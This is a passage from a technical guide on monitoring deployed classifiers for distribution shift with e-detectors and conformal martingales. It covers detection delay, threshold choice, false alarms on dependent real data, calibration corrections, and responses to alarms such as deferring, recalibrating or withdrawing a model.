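Halving the gap between the tested and true error rates makes the delay roughly four times as long. The tolerance and the margin therefore lengthen the delay considerably if the error rises to 20%, but much less if it rises to 30%. The threshold has less effect, since raising it from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the delay. A restarted test benefits from a higher threshold, because c = 100 guarantees an average run length of only 100 cases, slightly less than the 104 answers it takes to detect a rise to 20%.

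No other method can do much better at large thresholds. Lorden proved in 1971 that if the average run length is at least c, the worst-case delay is at least about ln(c)/g as c grows, where g is the growth rate of the best possible bet. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that Lorden's criterion measures the delay for the worst change time and the least favourable data before the change. Tze Leung Lai later derived a similar bound for a milder criterion that averages over the earlier data.

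The bound follows from the rarity of false alarms. If they come at most once in c cases on average, some stretch of f cases has at most an f/c chance of containing one. If a change occurs at the start of that stretch, the data observed during it are typically about e^(g × f) times as likely as they would have been without the change. The chance of an alarm within the stretch therefore rises to at most about f × e^(g × f)/c, which remains small until f is close to ln(c)/g.

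Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, extend the bound to hypotheses that contain many distributions. The growth rate is then measured against the distribution in the hypothesis that is hardest to tell apart from the new data. For the hypothesis "the error rate is at most 15%", that distribution has an error rate of exactly 15%. They also construct a detector for the average of any bounded loss that reaches the bound as c grows, even when the new distribution is unknown.

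### How far to trust the formula

The formula ignores the jump past the threshold. Shin and colleagues prove that the average delay is at most

ln(c)/g + v/g² + 1,

where v is the variance of the log payout after the change. For the 104 answers in the table, this upper limit is 158. The ticket in that example never pays more than 2, so the wealth at the alarm is below 200, which narrows the range to between 104 and 119 for a bettor who starts at the change. Restarted tests can be slightly faster, because a later bettor may overtake one who began with a run of right answers.

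Individual delays vary much more than this. They average 104 answers with a standard deviation of about 74, so a delay of 200 answers would not be unusual.

A wrong guess about the new error rate can do more damage. If the error rises only to 15%, the ticket designed for 20% takes about 1,200 answers to reach 100, while the best ticket takes 376. If the error stays below 14.5%, the 20% ticket loses money on average and the formula no longer applies. The operator can guard against this by splitting the money among several tickets. Splitting it equally among four adds at most ln(4)/g answers to the delay, or about 31 if the error rises to 20% and one of the tickets is designed for that rate. Shin and colleagues show that the average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, but warn that the maximum generally is not.

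The formula also assumes that g stays constant. In a conformal martingale, g shrinks as shifted cases join the comparison set, so the evidence may peak and then fade. For a moderate shift, a threshold in the millions may be higher than that peak, and an alarm is then unlikely however long the operator waits.

### The threshold with the lowest cost

The delay formula makes it possible to choose c from the costs. Let K be the cost of a false alarm, ρ the average number of changes per case, and h the harm per case between a change and its alarm. If false alarms come about once every c cases, the long-run cost per case is

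K/c + ρ × h × ln(c)/g.

The first term falls as c rises, and the second grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest threshold,

c = K × g/(ρ × h).

Suppose the error rate jumps from 10% to 20% about once in 50,000 answers, and the bettor tests the old rate of 10%. Take the harm per answer during the shift as the unit of cost, so h = 1. Since the shift adds one wrong answer in ten, an extra wrong answer costs 10 units. If a false alarm costs as much as 200 extra wrong answers, then K = 2,000 and

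c = 2,000 × 0.0444 × 50,000 ≈ 4.4 million.

The delay is about 345 answers. At 200 answers a day, real changes come every 250 days on average, the alarm follows each one in less than two days, and a false alarm comes about once every 60 years. Setting the threshold this high adds little to the delay, because each doubling of c adds only 16 answers.

A threshold ten times too low also raises the total cost more than one ten times too high, by 41% over the minimum compared with about 9%. An operator who can only guess K and ρ should therefore err towards a higher threshold. An error in g affects the delay more than it affects the choice of c. With the tolerance of 5 points, g falls to 0.009, the threshold that minimizes the total cost is about 900,000, and the delay grows to about 1,500 answers.

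Scarce labels lower the optimal threshold. Ramdas shows that an e-detector's budget for false alarms can be counted in labels instead of elapsed time, so a monitor that labels one answer in 20 has a false alarm about once every c labels, or 20 × c answers. Each label also takes 20 answers to arrive, so detection at a given threshold takes 20 times as many answers. Together, these effects divide the optimal threshold by 400, to about 11,000. The test then needs about 210 labels to detect a shift, which takes about 4,200 answers.

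The calculation assumes that changes are abrupt and that the time between them is much longer than the detection delay. It also assumes that the average run length is close to c, which is reasonable for Shiryaev–Roberts. With CUSUM, the operator should first use simulation to find the threshold that gives an average run length of 4.4 million, which will usually be much lower than 4.4 million itself.

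### Many monitors at once

A single monitor for all answers can take a long time to detect a problem in a small subgroup. Suppose the patients fall into 20 equal subgroups, and the error rate in one of them rises from 10% to 20%. The overall rate then rises only to 10.5%. Even a bettor who knew both overall rates exactly would need about 112,000 answers to reach the threshold of 4.4 million. A separate monitor for the affected subgroup would need about 345 answers from that subgroup, or about 6,900 answers overall.

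Twenty monitors also create 20 sources of false alarms, but the Shiryaev–Roberts threshold does not have to rise if each answer belongs to exactly one subgroup. Each answer brings one new unit of wealth to its subgroup's monitor, so the total wealth across all 20 monitors averages n after n answers. No monitor can reach c unless the total does too, so the average wait for the first false alarm from any monitor is at least c answers.

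The threshold must rise when every monitor uses every case, for example when 20 monitors apply different scores to the same stream. Each case then adds 20 units in total, so each monitor needs a threshold of 20 × c. This adds ln(20)/g to the delay, or about 67 answers at a growth rate of 0.0444. Overlapping subgroups, such as women and people over 65, need a smaller increase. If the limit is on the lifetime probability of a false alarm, the operator divides that probability among the monitors.

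An operator monitoring many separate streams, such as the same model at 100 hospitals, may also want to know which ones have changed. A natural goal is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the hospitals reported. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that limiting this rate conflicts with a finite average run length. When nothing has changed at any hospital, an operator who waits for the first alarm will eventually get a report in which every alarm is false, even if the average wait is made longer.

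They therefore divide the error by the expected monitoring time and limit this ratio, which they call "error over patience". If the ratio is at most α and the operator expects to monitor for at most H steps, the false discovery rate is at most α × H. For m streams, their rule reports the r streams with the most evidence if each has at least

m/(α × r),

using the largest r for which this holds.

One simulation monitored 100 streams for up to 400 steps and allowed a false discovery rate of 5%, so α was 0.05/400. A stream flagged alone needs evidence of 800,000, but ten streams flagged together need only 80,000 each. The shift was half a standard deviation, which gives g = 0.125. With these values, the delay formula predicts detection after about 109 steps for a lone stream and about 90 for a group of ten.

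The streams may depend on one another, for example when all the hospitals receive the same software update, but each stream's bets must remain fair to someone who sees the data from all of them. To limit the false discovery rate itself at every moment, the operator must make the stakes in each stream add up to at most 1, as for a lifetime limit. Late changes then again take longer to detect.

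## Checking that the guarantee holds on the actual data

Conformal martingales limit false alarms only if the scores are exchangeable while nothing is wrong. Data that arrive over time often violate this, even when the model performs as it did at calibration.

Suppose a ticket pays 1.5 if the p-value is below 0.5 and 0.5 otherwise. If the p-values are independent and uniform, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. But suppose they come in runs of ten that all fall on the same side of 0.5. Each p-value is still uniform on its own, so each ticket would be fair if bought alone. Half the time, though, the bettor wins the first eight bets and has 25.6 units, so the false-alarm probability is at least 50%.

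Five common features of real deployments can break the assumption:

| Cause | Example | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonality | Cases are harder every winter | Scores run high for months, then low |
| Serial dependence | Patients from one outbreak arrive together | One strange case tends to follow another |
| Overlapping labels | Each day, the model predicts admissions over the next 30 days | Consecutive scores share 29 days of outcomes |
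| A model that learns from the monitored scores | The model updates after every label | Scores drift while the model settles |
| One fixed calibration set | All new cases are ranked against the same 1,000 | A chance bias in the set affects every p-value |

### Alarms on every real stream

Weijia Han of the University of Washington led two studies of how such a monitor behaves on real data. The first, *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026), used three pretrained forecasting models, TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5. Each model stays fixed and forecasts the next 96 values of a series. An adapter corrects the forecast at each of the 96 steps with a separate slope and intercept. It keeps re-estimating these from the latest errors with a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating estimates as data arrive.

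A forecast's score is the sum of its 96 squared errors, each divided by the variance the adapter predicted, so a high score means the errors were larger than predicted. The monitor ranks each score among the last 250, bets on the rank using a mixture of 19 power betting functions, and raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20. After an alarm, the wealth resets to 1 and the adapter learns faster for 50 steps.

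This monitor has no proven limit on false alarms because it uses a sliding window and resets. Han and Qu therefore tested it first on independent synthetic scores, generated without a model. It raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs, even when the runs were as long as the longest real stream (52,117 steps). A 5% limit would allow an average of three false alarms in 60 runs.

They then ran it on five public streams: two of transformer oil temperatures, and one each of weather, electricity use and road traffic. Three versions of the monitor, three forecasting models and three random seeds gave 135 runs on clean data, with no errors added. The monitor fired in all 135, between 18 and 1,340 times per run. If the scores were exchangeable and the textbook guarantee held, at most about seven runs should have had any alarm.

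Another control ran the whole system on synthetic data without drift, made of a smooth pattern plus independent noise. All 60 runs raised alarms. The second study, *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced these alarms to the adapter's estimate of the noise, which started about three times too high. As the estimate improved, the average score climbed from 90 to 96, so each new score ranked above most of the previous 250. The bettor's wealth grew because the adapter was still settling. When the researchers held the noise estimate fixed, only 1 to 3 of 60 runs raised alarms, and with a warm-up of at least 2,000 steps none did.

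This does not explain the alarms on the real streams, where the monitor still fired in all 45 runs with the noise estimate held fixed. The sliding window and the resets do not explain them either, since Han and colleagues also tried a textbook conformal martingale, with a growing comparison set and no resets, and it reached 20 units in all 180 real runs.

### Overlapping labels

On an hourly stream, 96-hour forecasts made at noon and 1 p.m. share 95 of their 96 true values, so one surprising value enters 96 consecutive scores.

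To isolate this effect, Han and colleagues simulated labels and gave the scorer the true forecast and the true noise level, so that it had nothing to learn. In one version every forecast got fresh noise, while in the other consecutive forecasts shared their labels, as on the real streams. Each version had 60 runs of 20,000 steps. The textbook martingale reached 20 units in 2 or 3 runs with fresh noise and in 58 or 59 with shared labels, depending on the random numbers that broke ties. With the adapter learning, the counts were 1 or 2 with fresh noise and 54 or 55 with shared labels.

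The proof that shared labels break exchangeability is easiest to see with forecasts of two values instead of 96. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the squared errors, all independent. The first three scores are

s₁ = x₁ + x₂, s₂ = x₂ + x₃, s₃ = x₃ + x₄.

The scores are not exchangeable, because s₁ and s₂ share x₂ and so depend on each other, while s₁ and s₃ share nothing and are independent. If the scores were exchangeable, swapping s₂ and s₃ would change no probability, so s₁ would have the same relationship to both. With 96 values, two scores that are k forecasts apart have a correlation of (96 − k)/96, which is 0.99 for neighbours and reaches 0 at 96 forecasts apart, where it stays. The proof establishes only that the guarantee no longer applies, so the simulation was needed to measure how much worse the false-alarm rate gets.

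The correlation formula also suggests fixing this by testing only every 96th score. With the scorer that has access to the truth, these scores are independent and the 5% limit applies again. In the simulation with shared labels, the martingale reached 20 units on 0.9% of the spaced sequences, compared with 73.5% of equally long blocks of consecutive scores. On the real streams, it did so on 3–4% of spaced sequences and 63–67% of consecutive blocks, except that the weather stream stayed at 13–19% even with spacing. There is no guarantee for the real streams, because distant scores can still be related through the weather itself or the adapter's memory.

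On hourly data, spacing leaves only one score every four days. When Han and colleagues ran the spaced monitor live, it fired in 10 or 11 of 45 clean runs instead of all 45, but mostly because it had fewer chances to fire. Alarms per thousand scores fell only from 3.5 to 2.0 when labels arrived immediately, and from 4.0 to 3.3 when they arrived 96 steps late.

### Dependence without overlap

The real streams had problems besides overlap. When Han and colleagues scored only the first step of each forecast, which removes the overlap, the textbook martingale still reached 20 units in 27 of 45 runs. They also removed the adapter and scored the errors of the unchanged forecasting models. The martingale then reached 20 in all 45 runs when they compared the errors with their typical size in the training data, and in 39 runs when they compared them with the last 250 errors.

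Regular cycles can have the same effect. In the electricity stream, the correlation between scores rises again at a lag of 168 hours, or one week. In a simulation with fresh labels, the size of the noise rose and fell by half over a cycle of 5,000 steps. A scorer that assumed constant noise led to alarms in all 60 runs.

A different detector does not help if it bets on the same p-values. Han and Qu replayed the 135 runs with CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts e-detectors at thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and both raised alarms in every run. At 10,000, Shiryaev–Roberts fired at least 193 times per run, compared with a normal 1.3 to 5.2. Raising the threshold hardly helped either. In the second study, the textbook martingale reached 100 million units in 80 of 90 runs.

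One change seemed to work, but only because it left the bettor with almost no wealth. With a single power ticket of κ = 0.1 instead of the mixture, 5 of 90 runs reached 20 units, close to the 4.5 that the guarantee allows. But this ticket loses money whenever the p-value is above 0.077. By 60% of the way through each run, it had shrunk the bettor's wealth by a factor of more than e^10,000, far too much to win back in the next 960 steps, so the monitor would probably have missed a real change too.

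### What the alarms set off

The needless alarms did harm because the adapter responded to them. The worst case came at step 18,536 of the weather stream, after a short period of unusually large errors in which the monitor fired every 5 to 10 steps. Each alarm triggered a tenfold boost that made the adapter give new data more weight. The boost was meant to fade over 50 steps, but the repeated alarms kept it above eightfold, so the adapter overreacted when the largest error arrived. With TimesFM 2.5, its squared error reached about 115,000, roughly twelve times the 9,800 for the same adapter without a monitor. With the other two forecasting models, errors grew so large that the researchers' safety limit ended all six runs.

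Two design faults made this worse. The system could clip extreme errors before learning from them, but it turned clipping off while responding to an alarm. The response also set the adapter's memory to a length that was meant to be short, but this lengthened the memory because the adapter was already using a shorter one on this stream.

Han and Qu tested the parts of the response separately and found that the runaway errors came from a "soft reset", which multiplied the adapter's uncertainty estimate for its corrections by four. The boost alone did not cause them. In the second study, removing only the reset cut the number of runaway runs from 60 to 1 out of 450. Delaying the labels by 96 steps cut it to 2, but on the clean weather stream the monitored adapter still did worse than the unmonitored one.

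The delay also affects whether the adapter helps at all. In the first study, the adapter received all 96 true values immediately after each forecast, which would be impossible in practice because they had not yet occurred. It beat the unchanged forecasting model on 12 of 15 combinations of model and stream. Han and colleagues then tried two realistic schedules, one that used each true value as soon as it occurred and one that waited for all 96. Under these schedules, the adapter that the monitor was protecting did worse than the unchanged model in 29 of 30 comparisons, with median increases in error of 34% and 60%.

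Other adapters can do better. ORCA, a published correction method, reduced the error by 5% to 29% on all 12 combinations outside the weather stream when labels arrived 96 steps late. The textbook martingale still reached 20 units on ORCA's errors in all 45 runs, so reducing the error did not restore exchangeability.

### Five streams behind 135 runs

The 135 runs are much weaker evidence than 135 separate deployments would be, because they use only five fixed streams and the random seeds affect only details such as how the monitor breaks ties. Both studies examine mainly one adapter design, and all the forecasts are 96 steps long. The results do not give a false-alarm rate for a classifier like the one in the running example, whose cases may have separate labels and depend little on earlier cases.

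An alarm on a clean stream may also reflect a real shift, since traffic and electricity use do change and the researchers never showed that these streams were stable. They shuffled each stream's errors, attached them to the forecasts in the new order and ran the system again. The textbook martingale then reached 20 units in only 5 to 8 of 45 runs, instead of all 45. Shuffling removes both real shifts and ordinary dependence, so the drop could come from removing either one. The simulation with shared labels is stronger evidence that dependence alone can cause alarms, because nearly every run raised one even though nothing in the simulation changed.

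### Hypotheses that allow dependence

An operator can also test a hypothesis that does not require exchangeability. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model that gives, for every possible history, a range of probabilities for what comes next. For example, the model might give a robot that tries to move right a probability of success between 0.65 and 0.85. A ticket that pays 1.1 for success and 0.4 for failure is then acceptable, because even at 0.85 its expected payout is 0.995, which is below 1. Since each bet is fair given the whole history, dependence between observations cannot cause extra false alarms, but someone has to supply the model.

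The test of Timans and colleagues also allows dependence and requires only that the error stay within a limit. If the limit is 15%, a harder winter that raises the error from 8% to 12% does not threaten the guarantee. Overlapping labels can still threaten it, because the limit must hold given everything known when the bettor places the bet. If 29 of the 30 days that decide the next label have passed, the operator may already know that the prediction is probably wrong, which puts its expected error above 15%.

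### Correcting for a fixed calibration set

Even a small random bias in a fixed calibration set can cause false alarms. Suppose 52% of new scores, instead of 50%, exceed the median of the 1,000 calibration scores. Deviations this large are common. A bettor who notices this can buy a ticket that pays 1.04 for a score above the median and 0.96 for one below. The wealth then typically reaches 20 units after about 3,700 cases, even though the distribution has not shifted.

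*Finite-Sample-Corrected Conformal Test Martingales for Wireless Link Adaptation*, in the *Proceedings of the Fifteenth Symposium on Conformal and Probabilistic Prediction with Applications* (2026), known as COPA, proposes a correction. It uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the calibration set can misjudge any probability of the form "the score is below this value". With n calibration cases, the largest error is at most

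ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

for all but a share δ of possible calibration sets. With 1,000 cases and δ = 5%, this gives the margin of 0.043 mentioned earlier.

The method then subtracts from each payout the largest expected profit that such an error could produce. For example, the ticket that pays 1.5 for a score above the calibration median and 0.5 for one below has an expected payout of 1.043 if the true chance of a score above the median is 0.543, the highest the margin allows. The corrected ticket therefore pays 1.457 and 0.457, so the bettor cannot expect a profit at any probability within the margin. The protection fails if the calibration set's error exceeds the margin, which happens with probability at most δ, so the total false-alarm probability is at most δ plus the level of the test.

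The paper demonstrates the correction on a simulated wireless link. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, apply the same inequality to tickets of the Simple Jumper's kind, with the payout

1 + η(p − 0.5) − |η|ε.

The bettor chooses the stake η before seeing p. Since shifted cases never enter the comparison set, the evidence of a shift does not weaken over time. Shaer and colleagues prove that if the new cases are independent draws from one distribution, the test eventually detects any lasting shift that moves the mean p-value more than ε away from 0.5. The expected delay grows roughly with 1/Δ², where Δ is the mean p-value's distance from 0.5 minus ε.

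On damaged ImageNet photographs, this test was faster than an ordinary conformal martingale when the calibration set had at least about 500 images. With smaller sets, the penalty ε is too large. At δ = 10%, it is 0.122 for 100 cases, compared with 0.055 for 500. Neither correction addresses seasonality or overlapping labels, because both assume that new cases are independent draws from the calibration distribution.

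### A check before launch

Han and Qu recommend that anyone who reports an anytime-valid guarantee also report how often the deployed software fires on clean data, along with controls and tests for dependence. Based on the two studies, an operator could proceed as follows before launch:

1. Replay past data through the exact software that will run, with labels arriving as late as they will in practice. Record the alarms, but don't let the system respond to them.
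2. Feed the monitor independent synthetic scores, with a new calibration set in each run, for as long as the deployment is meant to last. At 200 answers a day, two years is 146,000 answers. A trial of 1,000 would probably miss the calibration bias described above, which takes thousands of cases to show.
3. If the model learns during deployment, run the whole system on synthetic data without drift.
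4. Shuffle the real cases and run the system again. If the labels overlap, shuffle complete forecast errors, as Han and colleagues did, because rebuilding overlapping labels from shuffled values would bring the dependence back.
5. Add a harmful shift of known size to the replayed data and check that the monitor detects it. This catches a monitor that is quiet only because the bettor has no money left.

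For each control, the operator should count the runs with at least one alarm. If the true rate is 5%, seven or more such runs out of 60 have a probability of only 3%. A low count is less conclusive. One alarm in 60 runs is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 8%, so an operator who needs to confirm a 5% limit should use several hundred runs. The pattern of alarms helps to locate the problem:

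| Where there are too many alarms | Likely cause | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Independent synthetic scores | The test itself, for example an uncorrected fixed calibration set | Add new scores to the comparison set, or correct the bets |
| Synthetic data without drift, whole system | The model's own learning | Use a longer warm-up, or monitor a frozen copy |
| Shuffled real cases | Start-up effects or learning | The same |
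| Only real cases in their original order | Dependence, seasonality or a real shift | Space the scores apart, or test a limit on the error |

The operator can investigate the last row by plotting the correlation between scores a day, a week and one label period apart. The Ljung–Box test combines many such correlations into one result, but it cannot replace counting alarms. In one of Han and colleagues' simulations, the test found dependence in 58 of 60 runs, although only 2 raised an alarm. On the weather stream, it found none because one enormous error dominated the calculation, yet the monitor raised at least 115 alarms in each run.

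An operator whose model keeps learning should also keep a frozen copy and monitor the copy's errors. Han and colleagues added a lasting change to the streams, and the adapter absorbed it within 96 steps, so its errors left little for a monitor to detect. Within 960 steps, an e-detector on the frozen model's errors raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs, while the same detector on the adapter's errors raised none. The detector also raised no alarms on the unchanged streams in that time. Over the rest of the stream, a live version that used every 96th score detected the change in 43 of 45 runs, but it also fired in 8 of 45 runs without the change. A monitor on the frozen copy therefore needs the same controls as any other monitor. The frozen copy also lets the operator check whether the updates still improve on the original model.

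## Acting on an alarm: defer more, recalibrate, retrain or withdraw

Some alarms are false, so the operator should begin with steps that take little effort and are easy to undo. The operator should first rule out a fault in the data, then pass more cases to people while looking for the cause. The operator should repair the model only after these steps, using the smallest change that is enough, and then restart the monitor.

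The table shows the downside of each response if the alarm was false, assuming that the classifier in the running example receives about 286 cases a day, answers 200 and defers the other 86.

| Response | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|
| Check the data | Some staff time |
| Raise the confidence threshold so that the classifier answers 50% of cases instead of 70% | People handle 143 cases a day instead of 86 |
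| Recalibrate on 100 new cases instead of the 1,000 old ones | The threshold typically misses its target by about three times as much |
| Retrain | Weeks of work, and a new model that may have faults of its own |
| Withdraw the classifier | People handle all 286 cases a day |

Burning Cost, a blog on insurance pricing, estimates that retraining takes a few weeks of a data scientist's time, plus validation and a committee's approval.

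### Checking the data and the monitor

A software fault can look like a distribution shift. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) gives an example from systems in which a reasoning model rates prompts for safety. If the model's output limit is too low, the model uses all of it on hidden reasoning and returns an empty reply, which the software records as a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens, three reasoning models each returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts. Recalibrating on such scores would build the fault into the new threshold, so the operator should check for empty fields, default values, changed units and recent software updates before changing the model.

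The monitor may also be what needs repair. One of Leong's monitors compares the distribution of the latest scores with that of a reference sample. Its false-alarm rate was 4.3% on harmless prompts like those in the reference sample, but 23.4% on a more varied mix of harmless prompts that included code and creative writing. Resetting the alarm level on the varied mix lowered the rate to 2.6% without changing the safety classifier.

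### Passing more cases to people

Raising the confidence threshold takes effect at once. Suppose the classifier answers 200 cases a day and now gets 20% of them, or 40, wrong. If the errors are mostly among the less confident answers, a higher threshold lowers both the number of errors and the error rate. If confidence is no longer related to correctness, answering 143 cases instead of 200 leaves the error rate at 20% but still reduces the wrong answers to about 29 a day.

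A classifier's confidence can stay high while its accuracy collapses. Leong cites recent work documenting this in safety classifiers. The operator can then choose which cases to defer by group rather than by confidence. With the new strain in the sepsis example, every child's record would go to a doctor, while the classifier would continue to answer for adults. If nobody knows which cases are affected and errors are dangerous, the safest response is to withdraw the classifier until someone finds out.

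A short withdrawal also produces good calibration data. If people decide every case for three and a half days, the operator has 1,000 labelled cases, provided the labels are available immediately. These cases represent everything that arrives, unlike the difficult cases that people normally receive. The classifier should keep running in the background so the operator can see what it would have answered.

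Changing the threshold also changes which cases the classifier answers, so a monitor that tracks the error rate on answered cases has to restart whenever the threshold changes, even temporarily.

### Recalibrate or retrain?

Paired martingales, as in WATCH, can suggest whether the inputs or the labels have changed. Ng and Ciletti, in *Martingale Tests for Model Misspecification in Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, also use martingales to select the repair. Their model predicts the next symbol in a sequence from the last few symbols. If a martingale with power bets passes its alarm level, the system restarts the model. If two martingales with learned bets both pass theirs, the model starts using one more past symbol. This works because, under their assumptions, the model can fail only if the source has changed or the model uses too few past symbols, whereas a classifier of patient records can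 fail in many other ways.

As a rule of thumb for insurance models, the blog Burning Cost suggests recalibrating when prediction intervals miss too often but the model's other accuracy measures are stable, and refitting the model when those measures have worsened too. The blog has not tested this rule, but it follows from the limits of recalibration, since moving a threshold can change a classifier's answers but not the order in which it ranks cases.

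Recalibration works only if confident answers are still right more often than less confident ones. If 20% of answers are wrong at every level of confidence, no threshold can bring the error rate down to 10%, and the operator has to retrain the model or withdraw it.

The lowest-threshold rule can hide this problem because it accepts any threshold at which no more than 10% of the answers on the calibration set are wrong. The classifier has an 80% chance of being right on its most confident case. If it is right, a threshold just below that case's confidence passes, and the classifier would then answer about one case in a thousand, with a true error rate of 20%. An operator can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of answers or by using the confidence limits of *Learn then Test*.

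Sometimes deferring by group is enough. In the earlier example of groups A and B, all the classifier's errors are in group B. If the classifier is equally confident about both groups, no confidence threshold helps, but passing all of group B to people removes the classifier's errors without retraining.

### When reweighting collapsed

If no new labels are available, the operator can try to recalibrate by reweighting the old cases to resemble the new ones. Leong tested this on four safety classifiers, which judge whether a prompt to a language model is harmful. Two were small models fine-tuned from the language model DeBERTa. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are about a hundred times larger.

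Each simulated stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, most of them harmful. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample. In 87% of 800 tests, it raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. With the 100-score window, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the change.

An alarm makes the classifier more cautious, so that it abstains unless its prediction set contains exactly one label. The alarm also triggers recalibration, which weights each of 300 calibration prompts by how much it resembles the new traffic, to try to keep coverage at 90%. Leong tested the recalibration separately from the monitor. The table shows the coverage for harmful prompts that another language model had paraphrased.

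| Classifier | Coverage before the shift | After the shift | After the shift, with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation (also DeBERTa) | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

Reweighting had almost no effect on three of the four. As in WATCH, the weights come from a second classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. Here the inputs were embeddings of 768 to 4,096 numbers each, and there were only a few hundred prompts, so the second classifier separated the two groups perfectly. It classified every calibration prompt as old with such high confidence that they all got the lowest permitted weight, 0.1, and equal weights have the same effect as no reweighting.

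A standard check would not have revealed the failure. The effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

measures how many equally weighted cases the weighted ones are worth. It was 300 out of 300, normally a good sign, because all the weights were the same.

Leong also divided harmless prompts at random into a false "old" group and a false "new" group. For Text-Moderation, the second classifier correctly sorted 94% of the prompts it had trained on, but did no better than chance on the rest. An operator can likewise test the second classifier on inputs it has not seen before trusting any weights.

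Reducing each embedding to 32 numbers made the reweighting work again on prompts from public collections of jailbreaks, which are written to make a model break its safety rules. Coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, coverage collapsed again for both.

These gains may be less useful than they seem. A prediction set with both labels always contains the true one, so coverage rises whenever the classifier abstains more, and Leong did not measure how often it abstained. The calibration prompts were also all harmless, while every new prompt counted as harmful. Weights based on the inputs can't fully correct for a change like that, so new labels are a safer basis for recalibration.

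### Which cases to recalibrate on

The cases that set off the alarm are a biased sample. For example, suppose the bettor's wealth is multiplied by 2 after a wrong answer and by 8/9 after a right one, and the alarm goes off when it reaches 100. Only a wrong answer can raise the wealth, so the last case before an alarm is always an error.

The total number of errors also depends only on how many answers came before the alarm. If the bettor starts with 1 unit, an alarm after 50 answers means that exactly 13 were wrong (26%), and an alarm after 500 means that exactly 79 were wrong (15.8%). This holds whether the true error rate is 10%, 20% or 30%, so the operator cannot treat the share of errors among these answers as an estimate of the true error rate.

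Cases that arrive after the alarm do not have this bias, as long as the new process is stable. Waiting for them takes time, though, so the operator may also want to use cases that arrived between the change and the alarm. That requires an estimate of when the change began.

Vovk and colleagues suggest running a martingale backwards from the most recent case until it detects a loss of exchangeability. The cases up to that point form the new dataset. This dataset tends to include a few old cases from before the shift, because the martingale needs some of them to detect the change.

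Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, provide a guarantee. For each possible starting point t, they take the cases before t and bet against exchangeability in reverse order. If the change really began before t, these cases are a mixture of old and new, so the wealth tends to grow. They rule out t once the wealth exceeds

1/(β × r),

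where β is the permitted error and r is the probability that the monitor would have raised no false alarm before t. With β = 5% and r = 0.8, the level is 25. The latest starting point that survives gives a safe cut-off, because every case from there on belongs to the new process with a confidence of at least 95%.

A similar test runs forwards from each t and rules out that t if the later cases are a mixture from before and after the change. The earliest t not ruled out shows which old cases came before the change. This helps the operator decide which past answers need review.

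The 95% confidence applies only when the alarm follows a real change, and the factor r accounts for this condition. If the monitor also has a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most 5%, the overall confidence is at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. With a finite average run length, no method can give an overall guarantee.

Earlier methods needed more information or a different kind of data. The method in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) works after an alarm from any detector, but the operator has to know something about the pre-change distribution. The method in *Conformal changepoint localization* (Hore and Ramdas, 2026) needs no such knowledge, but it is for a dataset of fixed length. After an alarm, the length depends on the data, which breaks the exchangeability the method relies on.

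All of these methods assume one abrupt change, but a gradual drift has no point after which all cases come from the same process. A single estimate such as PITMonitor's is then especially risky, because it tends to pick the strongest change instead of the first.

### How many new cases recalibration needs

For a prediction set with 90% coverage, the cut-off is the kth smallest calibration score, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1) rounded up and n is the number of calibration cases. With eight cases, k is 9, but there is no ninth score, so the set has to include every label. A usable cut-off therefore requires at least nine cases, and with exactly nine it is the largest score.

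Nine cases give 90% coverage only on average over possible calibration sets. If ties between scores are impossible, the coverage that a particular set achieves follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is c = k/(n + 1) and its standard deviation is

√(c(1 − c)/(n + 2)).

For a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is 9 percentage points with 9 calibration cases, 3 points with 100 and about 1 point with 1,000. With only 9 cases, the chance that coverage is below 80% is 0.8⁹, or 13%. An operator who responds to a false alarm by replacing 1,000 good calibration cases with 100 new ones therefore makes the calibration worse.

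The error rate of the running example's classifier varies slightly more, because only the answered cases count. Its standard deviation is roughly 3.6 points if the classifier answers 70 of 100 calibration cases, and about 1.1 points if it answers 700 of 1,000.

Frequent recalibration creates another problem. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, point out that with 500 cases and a target of 10%, there is a 48% chance that the true miss rate is above the target. If the operator recalibrates after every new label, the rate is almost certain to exceed 10% again and again. Their solution is to aim below the target by a margin that shrinks as the calibration set grows. The table applies their formulas to 1,000 cases.

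| Guarantee that the miss rate is at most 10% | Share of calibration cases the set may miss |
|---|---|
| On average over possible calibration sets | 9.9% |
| With 90% confidence, for one recalibration | 7.6% |
| With 90% confidence, for every recalibration on a growing set | 6.6% |

The strongest guarantee requires giving up only one more percentage point than the guarantee for a single recalibration. But with fewer than 53 cases, it requires every prediction set to contain every label. An operator who decides in advance not to recalibrate before 1,000 cases can start at about 7.7% instead of 6.6%, because they don't have to reserve any of the permitted error for recalibrations with fewer cases.

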